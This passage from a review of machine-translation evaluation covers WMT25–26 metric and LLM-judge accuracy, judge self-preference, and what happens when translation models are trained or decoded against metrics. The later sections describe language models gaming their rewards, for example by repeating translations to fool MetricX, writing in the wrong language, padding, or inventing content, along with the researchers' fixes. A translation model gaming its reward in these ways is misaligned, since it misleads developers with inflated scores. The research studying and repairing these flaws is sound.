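| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | Judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | Judge, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
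| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The best LLM judges ranked systems more accurately than YiSi-1 and chrF, but those two metrics, which don't learn from human ratings, were more accurate on single segments. BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels. References also helped the o3 judge, whose segment-level accuracy was only 0.499 without them.

Ties may explain part of the judges' weakness at the segment level. The sentinel metric sentinel-src uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It is correct only when people also scored two translations equally, so its segment-level accuracy of 0.193 is the share of translation pairs that people scored equally. Several judges were not far above this figure, and one, based on Llama 4 Maverick, was below it at 0.176. A judge that gives many translations the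 same round number would produce this pattern, because tie calibration can turn small differences into ties but cannot separate scores that are already equal. Ties affect system rankings less, because averages over many segments are rarely equal.

Ties cannot explain why COMET-22 fell behind BLEU, and replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the results. Lavie and colleagues list several possible causes: harder source texts, paragraph-length segments, more languages, and a wider range of translation quality. In an interview with Slator, a translation-industry news outlet, Lavie said that metrics such as COMET had absorbed biases from older training data.

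Some translation systems had also used these metrics in training. Excluding the systems that had probably done so raised COMET-22's system-level accuracy from 0.709 to 0.770, which only matched BLEU's.

The choice of test segments may also have favored overlap scores. To avoid paying annotators to rate near-identical translations, the organizers used only the half of the source texts that systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This selection could widen the range of chrF scores and so raise chrF's apparent agreement with people. Lavie and colleagues find the overlap scores' strong results surprising and call for more analysis.

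One entry, UvA-MT, tested likelihood directly. It scored each translation by the average probability that a version of Gemma 3, calibrated for this purpose without human ratings, gave to its tokens. UvA-MT's system-level accuracy was 0.466, lower than the 0.509 of sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translation at all. The same model was also an entrant in the translation contest, so some of the translations it scored were its own. Likelihood was poor at predicting which system people preferred here, but one entry is not enough to establish how useful it is in general.

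Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a difference in metric score between two systems must be to matter. The middle column gives the difference needed for 80 percent confidence that the metric scores differ by a statistically significant amount, and the right-hand column gives the difference needed for the same confidence that human scores do.

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant to people |
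|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The right-hand values are about three to five times as large. If a developer reports a 2-point gain from a GPT-4.1 judge, the difference in the judge's scores is probably repeatable, but annotators might not confirm the gain.

### The leaders in 2026

By WMT26, the best judges also led on single segments. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the official results for eight language pairs and adds TransRubric, an evaluation program by the same Tencent team. The segment-level measure was the correlation between human and metric score differences for pairs of translations:

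| Program | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

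The three leading judges used no references. Their large lead at the segment level suggests real progress since 2025, although the two contests used different segment-level statistics and language pairs. The machine-generated references planned for WMT26 may also have disadvantaged chrF and COMET-22.

The Tencent team concludes that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics. But in its own table, GEMBA-poly, a judge that uses an older Llama model, has a lower average than both chrF and COMET-22, so the advantage depends on the model. According to the subtitle of the official WMT26 findings, Lavie and other researchers concluded that "compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", so a good judge does not have to be one of the largest commercial models.

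A strong model seems to matter more than an elaborate procedure. In TransRubric, the judge checks a translation against a list of criteria, marks each error and its severity, and then gives a score. Its segment-level result was 0.008 higher than that of the official entry using the same Gemini model, and its system-level result was 0.004 lower. Tencent also ran TransRubric after the contest, whereas the official entrants had to submit their scores before the human ratings were complete. The list of errors may still help developers find out what went wrong.

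Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten annotators' scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for ten runs of TransRubric. This is not a fair comparison of reliability, because the first figure measures disagreement among ten people and the second measures variation between runs of one program, which can repeat the same mistake every time.

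The accuracy test is more informative. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9 percent of the time. The ten annotators averaged 54.7 percent, though three of them did better than TransRubric. The annotators probably had an advantage, because translation experts produced the correct answers by revising the annotators' own scores.

Some developers have already started using LLM judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency separately, without reference translations, and averages the two scores. The paper cites WMT25 as evidence that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human judgments, and reports the same pattern in Cohere's internal tests. The WMT25 results support this claim for ranking systems but not for scoring single segments, where MetricX-25 was more accurate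 than most of the LLM judges, including GPT-4.1.

### Where agreement breaks down

A translation in the wrong language should be easy to detect, but many metrics miss it. At WMT25, some systems translated into standard instead of Egyptian Arabic, into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or into Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each program could find catastrophic translations, which they defined as those with a human score below 10 out of 100. The test used the F1 score,

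F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic and R is the share of catastrophic translations that the program flagged. They gave every program the threshold that maximized its F1, so the results are optimistic. The human in the first row is a second annotator:

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
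| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| UvA-MT (likelihood) | 76% | 49% | 69% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Sentinel-src (source only) | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic scores look respectable only because catastrophic translations were so common. If about 61 percent of translations are catastrophic, flagging every translation gives an F1 of 76 percent. The program without access to the translations achieved that score, and COMET-22 and Claude 4 scored barely higher.

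Likelihood was far more useful here than for ranking systems. On Serbian, it did nearly as well as the judges and much better than COMET-22, perhaps because text in the wrong alphabet is improbable after a request for Cyrillic. People had no advantage on Icelandic, where the second annotator got 46 percent and GPT-4.1 got 54 percent.

Trained metrics are also less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. In 2024, Zouhar and other researchers tested metrics on biomedical translations in 11 language pairs, using new MQM annotations. The trained metrics lost much of their accuracy in this domain compared with overlap scores and neural metrics not trained on human ratings. The four domains of WMT22 had therefore made the trained metrics look more robust than they were. Training on ratings fits a metric to the kinds of text that people rated as well as to quality in general.

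Learned metrics can be similarly biased against particular languages. If most translations into a language were poor in the training data, a metric can lower its error by giving any translation into that language a low score. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained metrics are likely to do this for languages with little data. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests for such bias by comparing metrics' scores for artificial translations made to be equally good in different languages. It found that scores from nine metrics were not comparable across languages and that averaging them could conflict with human judgments. The paper proposes adjusting each language's scores to a common distribution.

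For very small languages, researchers may be unable to check their metric. WMT26 included Northern Sámi, which neither Garland nor Berger speaks. They made a test set from 2,000 Northern Sámi segments by leaving half unchanged and damaging the rest with random punctuation errors, missing or added words, and inserted pieces of the source text. A judge that detects every inserted English phrase could still miss a subtle mistranslation, and they acknowledge that this is far from a real test set.

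In a June 2026 study of literary translation, readers preferred human translations to machine output, but every metric scored the machine output higher. Kendall's tau between metrics and readers ranged from −0.318 to −0.075. If there were no ties, the metrics would have agreed with readers on only 34 to 46 percent of pairs, worse than chance.

### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on factors unrelated to quality. In 2023, Zheng and other researchers had language models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict both times in only 65 percent of cases. When the researchers padded answers with reworded repetitions, two weaker judges preferred the longer version about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for GPT-4. Some models also seemed to favor their own answers, but the researchers had too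 little data to be sure.

These judges are now several generations old, and scoring translations differs from comparing chatbot answers. Most judges at WMT score each translation separately, so the order of two candidates can't affect their scores. The source text also limits how long a reasonable translation can be, so padding is a greater risk for open-ended answers.

Separate scoring does not prevent a model from favoring its own output. The tests in *Hy-MT3* contain a suggestive case. Its TransRubric scores are averages from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of the translation systems under test. A second set of scores comes from a GEMBA prompt with an open OpenAI model as the judge. With their reasoning mode on, the four leading systems have these averages:

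| Translation system | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

The second judge reverses the order completely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a clear lead only when it is one of the judges, as one would expect if it favored its own style. But the two methods also use different prompts, and the differences in the GEMBA column are small. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks fifth under TransRubric and sixth under GEMBA, which gives little sign of favoritism. A human evaluation of the same translations could show whether it favors its own output. Without one, a judge whose developer made none of the systems under test is safer.

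### What training on human ratings fixed

Scores from learned metrics depend less on the exact wording of a reference. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs: five in which people ranked the reference above every system, and three in which it ranked much lower. BLEU's system-level accuracy was 0.151 lower in the second group than in the first, but COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. Several judges that used no reference were more accurate in the second group, one by 0.201. However, the second group covered translation into Russian, Chinese and German, and judges may know these languages better than some of those in the first group, such as Estonian and Icelandic.

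Recognizing fluent text has been a more mixed success. Another WMT25 sentinel metric, sentinel-cand, uses only the translation, so it can detect awkward language but cannot check whether the meaning is right. It still beat CometKiwi, which also uses the source, at ranking systems (0.572 to 0.526) and on segments (0.494 to 0.484). CometKiwi evidently made poor use of the source in this contest. Specially designed tests at WMT25 also found that current metrics had systematic gender bias and could give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, the same weakness that MetricX's artificial examples are meant to correct.

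The human ratings themselves may also put too much weight on some qualities. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) argues that rating methods have traditionally favored accuracy because a translation must first preserve the meaning. In its experiments, machine translations scored higher than human references on accuracy, but different rating methods and metrics ranked the systems differently. A metric trained on ratings that emphasize accuracy could therefore place a machine translation of a novel above a human one, even if readers care more about style and voice. More ratings of the same kind would help the metric predict those ratings, but not what the novel's readers value.

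## What happens when a metric becomes the target

When a developer keeps the output with the highest metric score, it is usually better than average, but the metric also tends to overrate it. Training a model on the metric adds the risk that the model will learn to write texts the metric overrates.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose again that a metric's score is F = Y + b, where Y is true quality and b is the error. Of two equally good translations, the one with the luckier error gets the higher score, so the winner among many candidates tends to be both good and lucky. If Y and b are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ² and ν², and the errors average zero, then

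E[Y | F] = μ + σ² / (σ² + ν²) × (F − μ)

where μ is the candidates' average quality. The fraction is the share of a gain in the metric that is real. In the earlier example of the range effect, the closely matched systems had σ² = 0.0625 and ν² of about 0.235, which makes the share 0.0625/0.2975, or 21 percent. If the candidate translations of one sentence varied in the same way, keeping the highest-scoring one would bring these average gains over a random choice:

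| Number of candidates | Gain in metric score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 0.29 |

The metric exaggerates the improvement almost fivefold, but quality does improve, and the gain grows with the number of candidates. This depends on the noise being normally distributed. If the metric occasionally makes enormous errors, the top-scoring candidates in a large pool will mostly be ones it badly overrated, and the gain in quality can shrink toward zero.

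One way to check the gain is to score the chosen outputs with a second metric. If its errors are unrelated to the first metric's, its average gain will equal the real one. But metrics trained on the same ratings often share errors. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second metric's gain will be (0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.235)/0.2975, or about 60 percent, of the first's, which is almost three times the real share.

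A model cannot learn to exploit errors that vary unpredictably from text to text, like those discussed so far, but it can learn to exploit a systematic flaw, meaning a feature that raises the score of almost any text. Suppose that repeating the last clause of a translation raises its score by 2 points and lowers its quality by 1, and that the model does this in one output out of 10,000. If the metric picked the best of 20 samples, a repeated clause would appear among the samples for about one sentence in 500. Training on the metric, however, rewards each repetition and makes the next one more likely, until the model may repeat clauses all the time. A flaw can therefore be too rare to affect a metric's correlation with human scores and still ruin a model trained on the metric.

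### How systems optimize a metric

Minimum error rate training, which Franz Och introduced in 2003, tuned the statistical translation systems of the time. These systems scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as its length and its probability under a language model. The tuning program translated a small set of sentences, kept a list of the best candidates for each, and searched for the weights whose top choices gave the highest BLEU score. It then repeated the process with the new weights until the lists stopped changing. When only one weight changes, each candidate's score changes linearly, so the top choice can change only where two candidates' scores are tied, and the program needs to compute BLEU just once between those points. Tuning adjusted only a dozen or so weights, so it had few ways to exploit BLEU's flaws.

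Minimum risk training adjusts all the parameters of a neural model. For each source sentence, the program samples a set S of candidates, scores each against the reference with a metric M that runs from 0 to 1, and minimizes the expected loss

R = Σ Q(y) × (1 − M(y))

Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

Q turns the model's probabilities for the sampled candidates into shares that add up to 1, and α controls how much the most probable candidates dominate. In the German contract example, Translation A, which was correct, had a probability of 0.012 and a word-overlap score of 0.50. Translation B, which had the wrong month, had a probability of 0.0005 and a score of 0.86. With α = 1, their shares are 0.96 and 0.04, and the expected score is 0.51. B scores above that average and A below it, so training makes the translation with the wrong month more probable.

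Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for text, works from individual samples. The program samples an output y, scores it, and changes the parameters in the direction

(M(y) − baseline) × ∇ log P(y)

where ∇ log P(y) is the direction that makes y more probable. An output that beats the baseline becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular recent version, the program samples several outputs for the same source and uses their average score as the baseline. It also divides by the standard deviation of their scores, which has a side effect. Scores of 60, 70, 70 and 80 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, but so do scores of 69.9, 70, 70 and 70.1. When all the samples are about equally good, the metric's noise becomes a full-strength training signal.

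Two other methods leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. Reranking by quality estimation scores each candidate against the source and keeps the best. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, but puts the model's other samples in the reference's place. From a set C of samples, it keeps the candidate with the highest average score:

argmax over y in C of (1/|C|) Σ M(y, y′)

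Suppose a contract takes effect on 1 May, but some sampled translations give the date as 1 March. If seven out of ten samples have the same month, a translation with that month will resemble more of the samples and probably win, even if the month is wrong, because a metric that only compares the samples with each other doesn't use the source. MBR decoding also takes more computation than reranking. With 128 samples, it needs 128², or 16,384, comparisons per sentence, while reranking needs 128 scores.

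### Early experiments with BLEU and ROUGE

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained their models by maximum likelihood, then by reinforcement learning with GLEU, a metric similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences, as the reward. On English–French, the reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of models from 40.35 to 41.16. But human raters, who scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, gave the translations an average of 4.46 before the reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. Human translations averaged 4.82.

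This result is weak evidence that the training exploited BLEU, because the gain was only 0.81 points and Wu and colleagues noted that a study of 500 sentences might miss a small improvement. But a developer who relied on BLEU would still have reported progress that readers did not notice.

The evidence from summarization is stronger. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared likelihood training with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L and with a mixture of the two. Five raters per summary scored 100 summaries from each model on a scale from 1 to 10:

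| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the best ROUGE scores but by far the least readable summaries. They often had short, broken-off sentences near the end, which ROUGE-L hardly penalizes. Adding likelihood to the objective lost some of the ROUGE gain but produced the summaries that people rated highest. ROUGE was therefore useful as part of the objective, as long as something else kept the text readable.

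The reward may not have caused the gains reported in such experiments. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) replaced the BLEU reward with a constant, which contains no information about quality, and BLEU rose by about as much. Their explanation was that reinforcing whatever the model samples concentrates probability on tokens that were already likely. They also found that training rarely made the right token the model's top choice unless it was already near the top.

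Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the tests under more conditions and reached a different conclusion. With more varied samples and better scaling of the reward, they found gains that concentration of probability alone could not explain. The dispute matters because, if the training in Google's early experiment was too weak to change the model much, its flat human ratings are poor evidence of how BLEU works as a target. Stronger methods could then produce both larger gains and worse exploitation.

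### Decoding with neural metrics

MBR decoding had its first clear success in human evaluation in 2022. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, by Freitag, Grangier and other Google researchers, used BLEURT, a learned metric, to choose among a model's samples. Professional translators rated the chosen translations as significantly better than the system's usual output, even though the chosen translations had lower scores on BLEU, which measures word overlap.

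Two years later, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, got a different result with a stronger translation model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each segment, chose one with each of many metrics, and then scored all the choices with all the metrics. The comparison was greedy decoding, which writes the most probable token at every step. These are some of the averages over 14 language pairs:

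| Selection method | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

Each metric gives its best score to the translations it selected. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL also score each other's choices well above greedy decoding, which looks like independent confirmation.

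Human annotators marked MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MetricX on Chinese–English, even though other neural metrics had rated the same translations as significantly better. Only one person annotated each translation, so small differences are uncertain, but the results clearly contradict the large gains on the metrics.

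In one Chinese sentence, a seller has not shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The annotator gave this translation 10 penalty points for accuracy. MetricX scored it as better than the greedy translation, which had no accuracy errors, with an error score of 0.26 compared with 0.66.

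Kovacs and colleagues think better translation models explain the conflict with the 2022 result. Selecting with one metric mostly improved fluency in languages with plenty of data, while accuracy usually suffered. Older systems had more fluency errors to remove. Gemini's greedy output already had fewer errors than the professional reference translations, so there was less to gain (a smaller σ² in the formula for noisy selection) and the metric's mistakes mattered more.

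Combining metrics worked better. In the most successful version, neural and word-overlap metrics each ranked the 128 candidates, and the program kept the candidate with the best average rank. This method made significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding and had the best human scores in five of the six language pairs. A bad translation that scores well because of a flaw in one metric is less likely to score well on the others, so averaging the ranks removes errors that the metrics do not share.

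Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference: the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They compared an ordinary improvement, moving from a 7-billion-parameter translation model to a 70-billion-parameter one, with the effect of COMET-based MBR decoding on the smaller model. With the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 percent of English–Chinese segments. With MBR decoding, they agreed on about 63 percent, and in most of another third, COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET rose even where chrF did not change. Comparing COMET with human scores from WMT24 showed a similar distortion, so the disagreement was not just a matter of chrF missing a real improvement.

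Using a metric to select training data also makes it less reliable for evaluation, but the effect is milder. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a quality-estimation metric. Models trained on filtered data mostly scored higher across metrics than those trained on random data. For example, CometKiwi filtering raised BLEU on English–Chinese from 21.7 to 26.2. But the metrics could not show which filter was best, because each gave higher scores to models trained on data it had selected. The milder effect makes sense, since a filter can only choose among existing texts and cannot reward a new kind of error.

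A common precaution is to evaluate with a metric that the developers did not optimize. To test it, Pombal and colleagues used human judgments of a WMT24 system that had chosen its outputs with COMET. It ranked first in every language pair according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. The numbers below are soft pairwise accuracies for comparisons between this system and others:

| Metric | All systems | Only the strongest rivals |
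|---|---|---|
| COMET, used for selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another neural metric did not help, and switching to chrF made the ranking much worse. ChrF was less exposed to the interference, but it was a poor measure of quality. MintAdjust, the paper's own method, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that were not selected with COMET. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. MintAdjust improved only slightly on plain COMET, although a version trained on more systems and using only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 over all systems.

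LLM judges can interfere in the same way. When a small judge called Prometheus 2 selected Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

### The automatic and human rankings of WMT25

The 2025 translation contest was a larger test, because many entrants had used metrics for training or selection. The organizers first published an automatic ranking called AutoRank. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains that, for most language pairs, AutoRank averaged the scores from MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, then converted the average to a scale on which 1 is the best score.

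Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with a human evaluation. In the human results that Kocmi and colleagues published later, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 14 of the 16. Some of the scores were as follows:

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Gemini, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini, human score |
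|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it using GRPO, with a reward from xCOMET and an LLM judge. The reward was closely related to AutoRank, although it used a larger version of xCOMET and its judge was DeepSeek V3 rather than GPT-4.1 or Command A. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training explains the discrepancy. They saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

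AutoRank's error came from its trained metrics. On English–Egyptian Arabic, all three scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, GPT-4.1 by 9.5 points out of 100. A metric without the target language as input can easily miss that a translation is in standard rather than Egyptian Arabic, but the judges' prompt named the language. The English–Czech scores split the same way by smaller margins, and human annotators agreed with the judges on both language pairs.

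Even so, Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system. It won 10 language pairs among entries limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, and it clearly beat Gemini on English–Chinese. Nobody evaluated a version trained without the metrics, so the contest cannot show whether the training improved its translations less than the scores suggested or made some of them worse. A ranking by the same family of metrics could not have shown this either.

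### Training on quality estimation

Training on a metric can improve translation quality. Direct Quality Optimization (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, 2025) is a variant of direct preference optimization that uses a quality-estimation model in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed that it improved translations. Metric scores also improved for languages not included in this training, which would be surprising if the model had only learned something specific to a few languages.

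In other cases, improvement turns into decline as training continues. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a weaker model, which it did with 99.5 percent accuracy. The reward model was then used to train the weaker model with GRPO. The reward rose throughout, but according to GPT-4o's scores, the weaker model's translations first came closer to GPT-4o's and then fell behind again. Researchers have found the same rise and fall with reward models for summaries. The trained model had begun to add content that was not in the source, and it ended up worse than a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations.

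GPT-4o is not a neutral judge because it wrote the translations used as the standard. But the added content is an error under any interpretation, and the 99.5 percent accuracy did not indicate it. The reward model had learned to recognize the weaker model's original output, but training changed that output. Li and colleagues therefore repeatedly retrain the reward model on the weaker model's latest translations.

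The most detailed account of the flaws themselves is by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation for languages that have few existing translations to learn from, so they used only source texts and a quality-estimation reward, MetricX-24. Its scores range from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For a sentence about USA Gymnastics that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese, these faulty outputs all scored well:

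| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Korean translation instead of Chinese | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 |

The repeated translation exploits MetricX's ability to work with or without a reference. When a model writes its translation twice, MetricX can treat the second copy as a reference that the first copy matches perfectly. In a preliminary experiment, a small Qwen model learned to repeat its translation in 100 percent of its outputs, but larger models did not.

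Different metrics have different flaws. In a controlled test by Kocmi and colleagues, CometKiwi gave copied English source texts an average score of 0.23 and reference translations 0.55, and its scores fell as the copied share increased. A developer would have to test for each flaw separately, because a metric that passes a test for copying may still fail to penalize output in the wrong language.

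Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two checks. A language-identification program first determines whether the output is in the right language, and an output that fails gets the worst possible score, −25. The others get

r = MetricX + 20 × F1

where F1, calculated as in the test for catastrophic translations, measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A program compares the words' embeddings and links pairs with similar meanings. Precision P is the share of the translation's words that have a link, and recall R is the share of the source's words that do. Invented content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall.

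The word check also had a flaw, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Models could raise the score by leaving source words untranslated, and the ordinary language check often missed the mix of languages. Liu and colleagues added another program that removes the foreign words before scoring.

They then trained LLaMAX, an open 8-billion-parameter translation model, with different parts of the reward. The table gives the share of outputs in the wrong language, the average length, and a version of BLEU for translation out of seven widely spoken languages:

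| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – |

Training on MetricX alone made an occasional error the normal output. Adding a language check fixed this, but the translations were still too long, and BLEU stayed below the original model's. Only the reward with both checks improved BLEU.

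A developer who evaluated these models with xCOMET would have drawn a different conclusion, because it scored the model without the word check slightly higher (70.8 versus 70.3), even with a penalty for the wrong language. The metrics also disagreed on a separate set of texts. Raising the weight of the word check from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but made the xCOMET and MetricX scores slightly worse. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by BLEU because the training had not optimized for BLEU. BLEU is usually less accurate than the neural metrics, but here it detected padding that they missed.

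Annotators compared translations by the original LLaMAX with those of the model trained on the full reward, without knowing which was which. On Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42 percent of cases and the original in 24 percent, with the rest tied. On English–Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. Annotators did not rate the models trained without the word check, so the evidence for the word check still comes from BLEU and translation length.

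## Why the most probable text is often not the best text

A developer can choose among a model's outputs without any outside metric by picking the one to which the model gives the highest probability. However, the most probable output can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

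Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is likelier than any one sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Yet that sequence has a probability of only 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so almost certainly nobody will ever see it. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their probabilities add up to 8 percent. The number of heads will be between 50 and 70 about 97 percent of the time.

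The most probable outcome of a distribution is its mode. The entropy is the average of −log P over outcomes drawn from the distribution:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With natural logarithms, one toss has an entropy of 0.673. For a sequence with 60 heads, −log P is 67.3, exactly 100 times as much, but for 100 heads it is only 51.1. The typical set contains the sequences of N tosses for which −log P per toss is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

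H − ε ≤ −(1/N) log P(x₁, …, x_N) ≤ H + ε

For 100 tosses and ε = 0.041, the typical set contains the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. As N grows, the set's total probability approaches 1 for any fixed ε. The mode, which is the single most probable sequence, is outside the set because its probability is too high.

Sampling from a language model, or drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, is like tossing a coin that favors heads 100 times. Searching for the most probable text is like looking for the sequence with 100 heads.

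### Empty translations

Translation systems usually use beam search, which builds several partial translations at once and keeps the k most probable after each new token. Greedy decoding is beam search with k = 1. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, called the mode, because it may discard a translation that begins with an improbable word and continues with very probable ones.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They tested an English–German model on 2,169 sentences:

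| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Mode missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search produced good translations only because it usually failed to find the most probable one. Larger beams found it slightly more often, and BLEU fell because the translations became too short. A larger, highly optimized model still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

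The cause is partly arithmetic. Every token multiplies the probability of a translation by a number below 1, and an empty output contains only the end-of-text token. Suppose the empty output always has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the tokens of the best translation average 0.6. A 20-token translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, which is higher than that of the empty output. A 40-token translation has a probability of about 1 in a billion, which is much lower. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the most probable output was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

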